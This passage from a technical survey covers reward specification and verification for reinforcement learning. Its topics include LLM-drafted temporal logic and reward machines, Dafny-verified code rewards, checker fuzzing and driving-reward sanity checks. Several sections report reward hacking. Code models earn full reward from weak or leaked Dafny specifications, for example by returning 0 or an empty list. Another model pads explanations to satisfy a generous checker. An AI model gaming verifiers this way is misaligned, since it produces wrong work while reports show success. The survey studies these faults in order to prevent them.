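Adding the raw numbers treats one watt-hour as worth one second. With the ranges in the second row, a watt-hour is worth 20 seconds, and with those in the third row, 3 seconds. Normalising therefore still sets an exchange rate, but one that depends on the ranges. If software estimates the ranges from samples, as in Bonsai, different samples can change the optimal policy. Like the scaling functions for hybrid systems, dividing by a range preserves signs but can change the order of policies.

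The shape of a goal tree also affects how much each term counts. Chan and colleagues grouped the antenna formula's five terms under two new headings, three under one and two under the other. Under their rule that the weights at each level add up to 1, this would change each term's share from 1/5 to 1/6 in the group of three and 1/4 in the group of two. Their printed formula stays the same only because it omits this normalisation.

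A high weight also does not guarantee that a goal takes priority. Suppose the parking rover has at most 100 steps, so the time penalty at step t is 0.18 × t/100. Cutting the last three steps from a 60-step manoeuvre reduces the total penalty by about 0.32. A one-step collision at full pressure adds a penalty of 0.27, so the rover gains reward by hitting a post if that saves those three steps, even though avoiding collisions has three times the weight of speed.

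### Specifications drafted by language models

With a language model, engineers can write specifications in English instead of formal notation. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to translate English into signal temporal logic. They first trained it on pairs of sentences and formulas, then used reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of four scores as the reward. The scores measure whether the generated formula has the right basic conditions, whether its meaning in English resembles the request, whether its length is close to the reference formula's, and how much its text overlaps with the reference.

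On two test sets, the model's accuracy was 68.4% and 59.9%, compared with 47.3% and 22.6% for GPT-4. Accuracy here is based on matching the symbols in the model's formula to those in the reference formula, so a correct formula can count as wrong if it is written differently. The researchers examined 100 of the model's formulas and found 6 errors in basic conditions, 15 in operators, 18 in numbers and 14 cases of redundancy.

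Software can test whether two linear temporal logic formulas are equivalent, even when they are written differently. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a model's output to valid syntax and gives the model relevant examples. With the small model Mistral 7B, this raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report in *NeuroNL2LTL* that 86% of their system's formulas passed its logical checks and 28% were equivalent to the reference. These figures come from small or older models, so they are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

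### Well-formed but wrong

A grammar determines which formulas are valid, but not which one the engineer meant. Fang and colleagues give these examples from a model before reinforcement learning:

| Requirement | Draft | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A signal stays below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later | Uses "eventually" instead of "always" | One low reading is enough |
| If there is an obstacle behind and the car is in reverse, apply the rear brake | Leaves out "in reverse" | The car must also brake when driving forward |
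| The temperature rises above 30 °C at some time between 2 and 4 hours | Requires it to be above 30 °C throughout that period | A brief rise is not enough |

These mistakes directly affect the reward. If the signal in the first row has values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the correct formula has a robustness of −0.6, while the draft formula has 0.2. The paper classifies the third mistake as redundancy, but the extra condition changes the requirement.

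Units cause similar trouble. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) have the language model call ordinary software to convert "10,000 ft" into 3,048 metres and "half an hour" into 1,800 seconds. If a draft required an altitude above 10,000 in a system that uses metres, its structure would still be correct, but an aircraft at 4,000 metres would have a robustness of −6,000 instead of 952. The team therefore reports accuracy with and without the numbers.

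Quansah and Bonnah's checks reject formulas that no trace can satisfy or that every trace satisfies. For the delivery robot, a model might produce "always, if parcel, then eventually depot". This formula passes because some traces satisfy it and others violate it. But a robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies it vacuously, so standing still is optimal.

They also use these checks to train the translator. It earns reward for valid syntax and for passing the logical checks, and loses reward if the draft needs repair. The reward doesn't depend on the request, so a translator that always answered "eventually parcel" would get the highest score. The training still helped, probably because the model had already learned from correct examples. Removing it lowered the share of equivalent formulas by more than 30%.

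Their system first writes each draft in a restricted form of English that has an exact translation into logic. An engineer can read the draft without knowing the symbols, then test it on a few short traces. For the delivery robot, these should include a successful delivery, a delivery through the wet corridor, and one in which the robot does nothing, which would expose the mistake above.

### Generated reward machines

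Language models have done better with reward machines, at least on short and precisely worded tasks. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to generate machines for 12 tasks, such as picking up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine gave the same rewards as an expert's machine for every possible sequence of events. The other six machines were malformed, so software could detect them. When the researchers supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct.

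The team trained its agents with expert-written machines, so the experiments do not test the whole process from sentence to policy. They do show that success depended heavily on accurate labels for which events had occurred. A vision-language model generated these labels from images. In one task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. Agents succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones.

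In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate both the reward machines and the code that detects events. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could intervene. Agents trained with these machines solved long tasks in grid worlds and a Minecraft-like game, while agents without them made little progress.

People had to correct some of the generated machines. In one task, the machine did not allow for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. The same omission in the delivery robot's machine would leave it in the "carrying" state after the robot had dropped the parcel, so the robot could collect the reward at the depot without it. In robot-arm tasks, the machines had the right events but the wrong reward values. Agents learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to rescale the rewards. A language model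 acting as judge was the only check on another 1,000 generated machines.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also give a proof that their machines preserve the optimal policy if no loop has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can earn before it. With discounting, these conditions are not enough. Suppose the goal is worth 1, an optional key is worth 0.1, and γ is 0.99. Going straight to the goal in 10 steps returns 0.91. Picking up the key on step 5 and arriving on step 15 returns 0.96, so the agent takes a detour that the original task would not reward. Potential-based shaping would avoid this.

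## Program specifications as rewards for language models

A language model can draft formulas or reward machines for other agents, but it can also be the agent whose reward comes from a specification. Developers train coding models by running their programs on tests and rewarding the model when its program passes. But tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can still pass. Some researchers therefore reward the model when a program verifier can prove that its program meets a formal specification on every possible input.

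### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its preconditions, which begin with `requires`, restrict a program's inputs. Its postconditions, which begin with `ensures`, state what must be true of the result whenever the inputs satisfy the preconditions. For example, a program that computes r, the square root of n rounded down to a whole number, might require n ≥ 0 and ensure r² ≤ n < (r + 1)².

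Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas called proof obligations and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver proves them all, the program meets the specification. Loops usually also need invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass. For a loop that searches a list for x, a suitable invariant is that x does not occur in the part searched so far. A rejection can mean that the program is wrong, or only that it lacks an invariant.

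The simplest reward is 1 if Dafny accepts the program and 0 otherwise, but an untrained model may almost always get 0. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give partial credit equal to the weighted share of obligations that the verifier can prove, and add a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. Suppose a task has three postcondition obligations and two array-bounds obligations, and the two categories have weights of 1 and 0.5. If the verifier proves two of the postcondition obligations and both array-bounds obligations, the reward is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.78, compared with 1 + 2 = 3 for a complete proof.

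On unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for an all-or-nothing reward. Ma and colleagues also penalise any change to the specification, but they detect changes by comparing it with the original, so the check cannot reveal a fault in the original.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

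Suppose a designer wants a model to learn to sort lists, and writes only one postcondition, that the output is in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which always returns an empty list, so the program earns the full reward. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the postcondition holds vacuously, like the UPPAAL property about perfect driving.

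The following table shows which outputs different postconditions accept for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Postcondition | [] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In order, same length as the input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In order, same length, only values from the input | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| In order, a permutation of the input | No | No | No | Yes |

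Only the last postcondition describes sorting. In Dafny, adding `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` fixes the specification by requiring every value to occur the same number of times in both lists.

An overly restrictive precondition can also let an incorrect program pass. With `requires |a| == 0`, the empty-list program would satisfy even the repaired postcondition, because it would only have to work for empty inputs.

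### Full reward for the wrong program

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a May 2026 master's thesis at MIT, Tan found similar faults in a real training run. Tan took 883 programming problems with Dafny specifications from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 618 of them, writing eight programs each time it was given a problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or changed the specification. The learning algorithm compared each reward with the average for its group of eight and made programs that scored above it more likely.

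On the other 265 problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and ended at 0.539. Tan describes this as a rise in verified programs, but the average includes the 0.1 reward for programs that compile but fail verification. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification.

Tan then read the programs that the software had logged for five of these problems, and found two main faults in the specifications:

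- **Weak postconditions.** One problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0.
- **Leaked answers.** In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function for the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal it. The model's program simply called the function.

The cowbell program is wrong. The farm program gives the right answer if the formula is right, but the model earned its reward without working anything out, so it learned little about programming from the problem.

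Tan concludes that the reward was "correct relative to the specification", but that the specification was too weak to define the intended task. The cowbell example clearly supports this, but five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from faulty specifications. Tan's choice of data may also have made weak specifications more common. Bursuc and colleagues generated 883 Dafny tasks from the same source and kept 677 after quality checks, so Tan's first run apparently included 206 tasks that they had excluded.

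### Training on better specifications

For later runs, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Weak specifications cannot explain the whole drop from the earlier runs, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources.

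A 30-billion-parameter model did better when it could make up to four attempts and see Dafny's error messages between them. It solved 31.1% of the unseen tasks, up from 5.4% before training. Tan's abstract instead reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7%. The 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward of 0.097, which a model could get even if none of its programs passed verification, as long as 97% of them compiled.

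Better specifications can also slow learning, because they remove the many easy successes that weak specifications allowed. The algorithm learns nothing from a group in which all eight programs earn the same reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, if each program succeeds with probability p, a group contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01. When successes are this rare, the model needs partial credit or tasks closer to its ability.

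### How common the faults are

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions in three languages. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. This sample probably overstates the share of weak specifications in the benchmark, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy. But successes matter most for training, because they earn the full reward.

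Other reviews have found similar problems. For *AxDafny* (2026), a language model compared 250 specifications with the original problem statements and flagged 14, which the team then corrected. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 benchmark entries in the language Lean with faulty specifications. Some faults are as small as an "or" in place of an "and", or a missing pair of brackets.

A designer could catch the crudest cases before training by giving Dafny a useless program for each task, such as one that returns 0 or an empty list. If Dafny accepts the program, the specification needs attention. This check would take 883 verifier calls for Tan's 883 tasks, compared with about 200,000 in the first training run.

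### Testing specifications with wrong answers

A more thorough test is to count how many wrong answers a specification rejects. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this count as part of a reward. Its model has the reverse task of writing a specification for a working program. Dafny's verdict alone is a poor reward here, because every program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`.

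A specification is sound if it accepts everything the program does, and complete if it accepts nothing else. Verification establishes only soundness. One way to estimate completeness is to run the program on sample inputs, replace the outputs with wrong ones, and check whether the specification rejects them. For example, suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Specification A requires the result for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every element. Specification B also requires it to be one of the elements, so it rejects some wrong outputs that A accepts.

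| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

A specification earns 0.05 if software can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Specification A therefore earns 0.625 and B earns 0.875.

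Trivial annotations such as `ensures true` earn 0. Without this penalty, they would earn 0.50 for verifying, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify.

The earlier *Re:Form* (2025) also found that its model wrote weak specifications that verified easily, and added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. This reward depends on the quality of the reference. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a program searches a list for a name, but the reference specification places no condition on the result when the program reports no match. That specification rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with the reference-based reward produced a specification that rejected 5, and SpecRL's model produced one that rejected all 8.

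On 232 longer programs, SpecRL raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's single attempts that verified from about 5.4% to 10.4%. The average share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. This average appears to include specifications that did not verify, in which case the verified ones account for at most 10.4 of the 24.3 points. The remaining points may come from correct specifications that failed to verify because they lacked an invariant, or from false ones that reject right and wrong outputs alike. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the share of wrong outputs rejected, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

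The test suites contain about 12 wrong outputs per program, so they can miss faults. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which tested postconditions against faulty program versions generated in two ways, gives some idea of the risk. In some comparisons, about a fifth of the sets of postconditions that passed one kind of test were still incomplete. SpecRL also requires executable specifications and treats the program as correct, so if the program has a bug, a specification with a perfect score describes that bug.

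A designer who has correct outputs could use the same kind of test to check a specification before a model learns to write programs from it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes simple ways to turn correct outputs into wrong ones, such as changing a number slightly or deleting an item from a list. Deleting an item from a sorted list would show that the sorting postcondition is too weak. Tan's cowbell specification would also fail the test, because it accepts every wrong answer that is not negative.

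But the farm specification would get a perfect score, because an exact formula rejects every wrong answer, so leaked answers need a separate check. Bursuc and colleagues partly address this problem with ghost functions, which Dafny allows in specifications but not in code that runs.

### Proving that a task contradicts itself

A specification can also be so strict that no program can satisfy it, in which case the model can never earn the full reward. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, therefore accepts machine-checked proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other.

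A related fault occurs when a task's tests contradict its description, so that only programs that ignore the description can earn the reward. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove such conflicts before a model attempts the task:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.
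2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
3. A third agent connects each test to the function, and Lean checks whether the function passes.

In one example, the web framework Django should write years with four digits, so year 1 becomes "0001", but a corrupted test requires "001". The Lean function pads the year to four digits, and a Lean proof shows that its output differs from the one the test requires. Any program that agrees with the function therefore fails the test.

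Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 software tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, and measured false alarms on the original versions. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each task directly, taking a majority of five votes. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Detected | Proved in Lean | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
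| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2 | None | 39.8 | 0 | 2.3 |

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard misses far fewer conflicts, the result Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise, because it can report that it has reached no conclusion, which the judge never did. Inconclusive results are still useful because a person can review those cases. A Lean proof is also easier to check than a model's judgement.

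The proof covers only the Lean versions of the description and the tests. In a manual audit of 60 proofs, the translations were faithful in 52 cases, weak in 2 and spurious in 6. One proof reached the right verdict without using the value that the test required, so it would have reported a conflict for any value. Of 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard detected 9, proved 8 of those, and was inconclusive on 12.

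SpecGuard would not detect the weak sorting postcondition, because a correct sorting program satisfies both the postcondition and the description. Designers therefore also need completeness tests.

### Testing the code that gives the reward

Even with a good specification, software has to extract the program from the model's answer, run the checks and turn the result into a numerical reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, or testing with many automatically generated inputs, to look for faults in this software. Ray's tool generates mostly wrong answers and submits each one to a faulty checker and a stricter one. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepts points to a possible bug.

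| Type of answer | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty checker | Accepted by the strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Commands to other software, in JSON format | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the faults, so these rates show that the method can find bugs but don't measure how common bugs are. The tool can also measure the effect of individual fixes. For short programs, checking a function's return value instead of accepting printed text reduced the number of accepted wrong answers from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0.

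The faults also mattered when a program searched for high-scoring answers. With the faulty arithmetic checker, a simple search reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers.

Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the strict checker's rules counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not in the required format, so whether this is a fault depends on the task. Another, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but it could not read any of them in the format supplied. Its checks never ran, so the result does not show whether they work.

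The strict checker only approximates correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether the explanation cited the features that mattered. Before training, the team measured how often several imperfect checkers preferred the worse of two explanations.

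One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. During training, the model began citing more features than it needed. The model's reward from the checker reached 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised true reward to 0.871 on average.

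Another checker tested only whether the model had stated the right decision. It ranked explanations no better than chance, and in training it gave almost every answer the same reward, so the model learned nothing on 137 of 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the audit, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would occur. The failures recurred with other models and settings, but the amount of damage varied. An audit can therefore give a designer good reason to reject a checker that is too generous, but not a reliable estimate of how much harm it would do.

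## How the cases differ in what they express and what they check

All of these languages turn a requirement into a number, but they suit different tasks and leave different parts of the work unchecked. Every agent trains in a simulator or on a real machine, so the environment column below covers only formal models.

| Language | History and counting | Time and continuous quantities | Probability | Where scaling and shaping are written | Formal environment model | Guarantee |
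|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | By hand, in bounded variables | Steps; rounded quantities | Yes | In the language | Required | Best and worst expected rewards over all policies in the model |
| RDDL | By hand, in variables | Steps; real numbers | Yes | In the language | Required | Well-formed definitions; invariants in visited states |
| Reward machines | Regular patterns; counts up to a fixed limit | Steps; quantities only through event labels | No | Rewards in the machine, shaping in the compiler | Not needed | Same rewards as the source formulas; shaping keeps the optimal policies |
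| RML | Unlimited counts and stored data | Events, which can carry numbers | No | Outside | Not needed | A correct verdict on each trace |
| LTL | Patterns over endless runs; no unlimited counts | Steps; quantities only through labels | As the score | In the compiler | Needed only to choose safe parameters | Faithful translation once the parameters pass a threshold |
| SPECTRL | Sequences and choices of subtasks | Steps; continuous quantities | No | In the compiler | Not needed | Shaping keeps the order of runs, but not of averages |
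| STL | Patterns within time intervals | Real time; continuous quantities | No | Margins in the language, rescaling outside | Not needed | The sign of the robustness matches the formula |
| dL | By hand, in variables | Real time; differential equations | No | Outside | Required | Safety of every controller that obeys the monitor |
| UPPAAL | Locations and bounded counters | Real-valued clocks; rounded quantities in exhaustive checks | Only in statistical checks | In the language | Required | Stated properties of the reward in every reachable state |
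| Inkling | Goals for a whole run | Steps; continuous quantities | No | In the compiler | Not needed | None proved |
| RLML | By hand, as extra states | Steps only | No | In the language | Required | Correct format |
| GO4RES | Current measurements | Continuous quantities | No | In the language, as weights | Not needed | None proved |
| Dafny | Any relation between input and output | No time; whole and real numbers | No | Outside | Not needed | An accepted program meets its specification on every permitted input |

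Proving claims about optimal policies requires a model of the environment, because the same rewards can favour different policies in different environments. If the delivery robot's dry route were as short as the wet one, even a tiny penalty on the wet route would make the dry one optimal. Without a model, a tool can still prove properties of individual traces or of the translation from formula to reward.

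Where a designer writes the scaling also limits what a check can cover. In PRISM and UPPAAL, the reward formula is part of the model, so a query uses its numbers. The scaling functions for hybrid systems and the partial credit for Dafny programs are in separate code, which the proofs do not cover.

### Five objects of verification

Someone who reports having verified a reward function may have checked any of five things:

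| Object | What the check establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's form | The definition is legal and gives a number for every step | RLML's test that the reward table is square |
| Its values | Rewards have the required sign, size or order | A UPPAAL query about rewards off the road |
| The translation | The reward agrees with the specification | The proof that a reward machine matches its formulas |
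| The optimal policies | The best policies behave as required in a model | PRISM's multi-objective query |
| The trained policy | One particular agent behaves as required | Storm's calculation for a trained network |

A trained policy needs a separate check even when its reward looks satisfactory. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used software to generate a PRISM model from a grid environment and build a shield against slipping into lava. An agent without the shield settled at a reasonable reward but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

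### One missing requirement

Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes "eventually parcel, then eventually depot" and leaves out "always not wet". A compiler turns this formula into a reward of 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the wet route from the parcel returns 9 and the dry route 5.90, so the optimal policy goes through the wet corridor. These are the results of some possible checks:

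| Object | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Syntax, types and table sizes | Passes |
| Values | A wet step never earns more than a dry step | Passes, since both earn 0 |
| Values | Every wet step earns a negative reward | Reveals the defect |
| Translation | The reward is faithful to the formula | Passes |
| Optimal policies | Every optimal policy delivers the parcel | Passes |
| Optimal policies | No optimal policy enters the wet corridor | Reveals the defect |
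| Trained policy | The agent satisfies the formula | Passes |
| Trained policy | The agent never enters the wet corridor | Reveals the defect if the agent has learned the wet route |

The three checks that reveal the defect all mention the wet corridor. A designer who had the requirement on a list but accidentally left it out of the formula would probably write at least one of them, while a designer who never thought of the requirement would write none of them and see every check pass.

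The revealing checks also differ in strength. A penalty below the threshold would pass the check for a negative reward but fail the check on optimal policies. The check on optimal policies would pass vacuously if the designer had left the wet corridor out of the model too.

Another approach is to test the formula with runs it should reject, just as Huang and colleagues use wrong outputs to find weak postconditions. For example, the formula accepts a successful delivery by the wrong route, which exposes the omission, but the tester has to recognise that the run is wrong.

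### Eight sanity checks for driving rewards

People can often say which of two runs is better without writing a specification. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) bases some of its eight sanity checks on such judgements. The researchers reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, mostly with their authors' help.

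| Problem | A failed check is | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The reward contains unsafe shaping | A fault | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| The reward ranks two runs differently from people | A fault | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| The reward accepts too much risk | A fault | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
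| The agent can learn a loophole | A fault | No catastrophic case; one car kept to the centre of the track at the expense of a better line |
| A desired outcome is missing | A warning | No count |
| Two terms measure the same outcome | A warning | No count |
| The designer tuned the reward by trial and error | A warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
| The published description is incomplete | A warning | 9 of 10 papers |

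The risk check compares staying parked with a gamble. The gamble is a trip that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. If G is the return of a run, the reward is indifferent when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A successful trip returns 10 and a crash halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15, so driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 0.6. At that probability, there are 1.5 successful trips per crash, or 20 kilometres of driving including the 5 before the crash. With this kind of reward, the accepted distance per crash always equals the penalty, as long as a crash is worse than staying parked. A designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of a million.

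None of the nine rewards came close to that. Even under the most cautious one, a driver who crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable, according to a rough estimate from accident statistics. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A huge penalty could teach an agent early in training never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final task stays the same, but the designer still has to work out the true value.

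The check that compares runs would reveal the delivery robot's missing requirement. Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting, so both routes return 10. This tie is a failure because people would prefer the dry route. Somebody has to think of comparing the two routes, but they don't need to have written the requirement down first. Seeing the runs side by side may remind them of it.

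*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these checks. It objects that people cannot work out by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in traffic, a fair criticism of the loophole check. A model checker could do some of this work by searching for optimal policies with bad outcomes, but someone would have to list those outcomes, and the model would have to be small enough to search.

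### Testing the code around the reward

A correct reward function can still produce a bad agent if the code for the environment or the learning algorithm contains a bug. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) uses property-based testing to look for such bugs. The programmer writes a property that should always hold, and software tests it on many generated inputs.

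| Code | Property |
|---|---|
| Any environment | Every state has a legal observation, and no run starts in a final state |
| Braking-car environment | Braking never moves a car backwards |
| Braking-car reward | At equal speeds, a car further from the obstacle earns at least as much |
| Any learner of this kind | Learned values stay within the range of the computer's numbers |
| Action selection | The agent explores with the intended probability |
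| Learning update | The result matches a formal definition of the algorithm |

The properties can come from experience. Three tests of the car's physics correspond to bugs in the team's first version.

To measure how well the tests work, the team made small changes to the code, called mutants, and counted how many the tests detected. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024) reports the counts for eight problems, which total 167 detected out of 194 valid mutants. The tests detected at least 90% of the mutants for six problems, and 73% and 77% for the other two. Generic tests, which work for any problem written with the team's library, caught almost half of the mutants without extra effort from the programmer.

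The scores overstate the strength of the reward tests. One test requires that a car further from the obstacle earn at least as much as a nearer one, and another requires that a slower car earn at least as much as a faster one. A reward of 0 in every state would pass both. The actual reward is −100 at the obstacle and otherwise depends only on how hard the car brakes, so the speed test cannot fail. Mutation testing also changes only existing code. If the designer never wrote a penalty for the wet corridor, there is nothing to change, so a perfect score would not be evidence that the reward is complete.

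### Checking a highway agent against a B model

Property-based tests check the code, but a trained agent can behave badly even when all the code is correct. In *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025), Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel connect a trained highway-driving agent to a model in B, a language based on set theory. A B model has variables and operations, and the operations have guards like those in PRISM.

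The driver has five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, and move left or right. Once per second, the tool ProB reads the positions and speeds of the cars and evaluates the guards, which determine which actions are permitted. The guard for speeding up, for example, requires a gap of at least 40 metres to the car in front. The agent then takes the permitted action it values most, so the model acts as a shield. The team also ran the agent without the shield and tested the recorded runs against separate requirements.

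The first reward gave −1 for a collision, 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lane and up to 0.5 for speed. After seeing how often the agent crashed, the team changed the collision reward to −2 and the lane reward to 0.2, and trained a second agent. The figures are percentages of 1,000 runs, each up to 60 seconds long:

| Requirement | First reward | First reward with shield | Changed reward | Changed reward with shield |
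|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 45.4 | 91.8 | 78.5 | 97.4 |
| Speed above 20 m/s | 93.4 | 91.4 | 76.9 | 83.0 |
| Safe distance from other cars | 6.4 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 70.5 |

Neither reward contains a term for keeping a safe distance. The check exposed this omission because the team had listed the requirement separately from the reward. A check on wet steps would expose the delivery robot's defect in the same way. The higher collision penalty may not account for all of the improvement from the first reward to the changed one, because the team changed two numbers at once and compared one agent for each reward.

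The runs also showed a problem that a better reward might not solve. In almost all the collisions that the second agent still had when using the shield, the car was already at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second, behind a slower car. The permitted action, "slow down", therefore had no effect. When the team lowered the minimum to 19, the car sometimes fell behind all the traffic and drove alone.

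The description of the reward seems to be incomplete, which is the last item on Knox and colleagues' list. The listed terms allow a reward of at most 0.6 per second, but the first agent's total reward averaged 30.41 over 38.85 seconds, or about 0.78 per second. The simulator probably rescales the reward, in which case the agent did not learn from the printed numbers.

These results are estimates, not proofs. The best result, 97.4%, has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way and applies only to traffic like the simulator's.

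### Machine-checked proofs about rewards and learning

Proof assistants can check some of the remaining steps, including the translation from specification to number. *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (Chevallier, 2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to turn temporal logic on finite traces into a loss, a score that a neural network is trained to minimise. The proof shows that as a smoothing parameter tends to 0, the loss tends to 0 exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. Isabelle then generates the code used in training, which avoids errors from translating the definition by hand.

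The smoothing makes the loss differentiable, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit as the smoothing parameter approaches 0. With a parameter of 0.1, for example, the smooth maximum of 0 and 0 is about 0.07. The software also rewrites "not next wet" as "next not wet". On the last step of a trace there is no next step, so the original formula is true but the rewritten one is false. Chevallier points out this exception, but a designer who used the code without reading the thesis could miss it.

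Other proofs concern the theory of MDPs. In *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021) derive the Bellman equation for finite MDPs and prove that an optimal policy exists when γ is below 1. They also prove that, in finite time, value iteration gets within any chosen margin of the optimum and policy iteration reaches it exactly. In the process, they found and repaired weaknesses in the pen-and-paper proof they started from.

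Such results can make checks of optimal policies more trustworthy. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that Isabelle passes every proof through a small kernel, so a bug in the surrounding tools cannot produce a false theorem. Isabelle can also turn suitable definitions into executable code. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) applies the same approach to factored MDPs, in which several variables describe each state, as in PRISM and RDDL.

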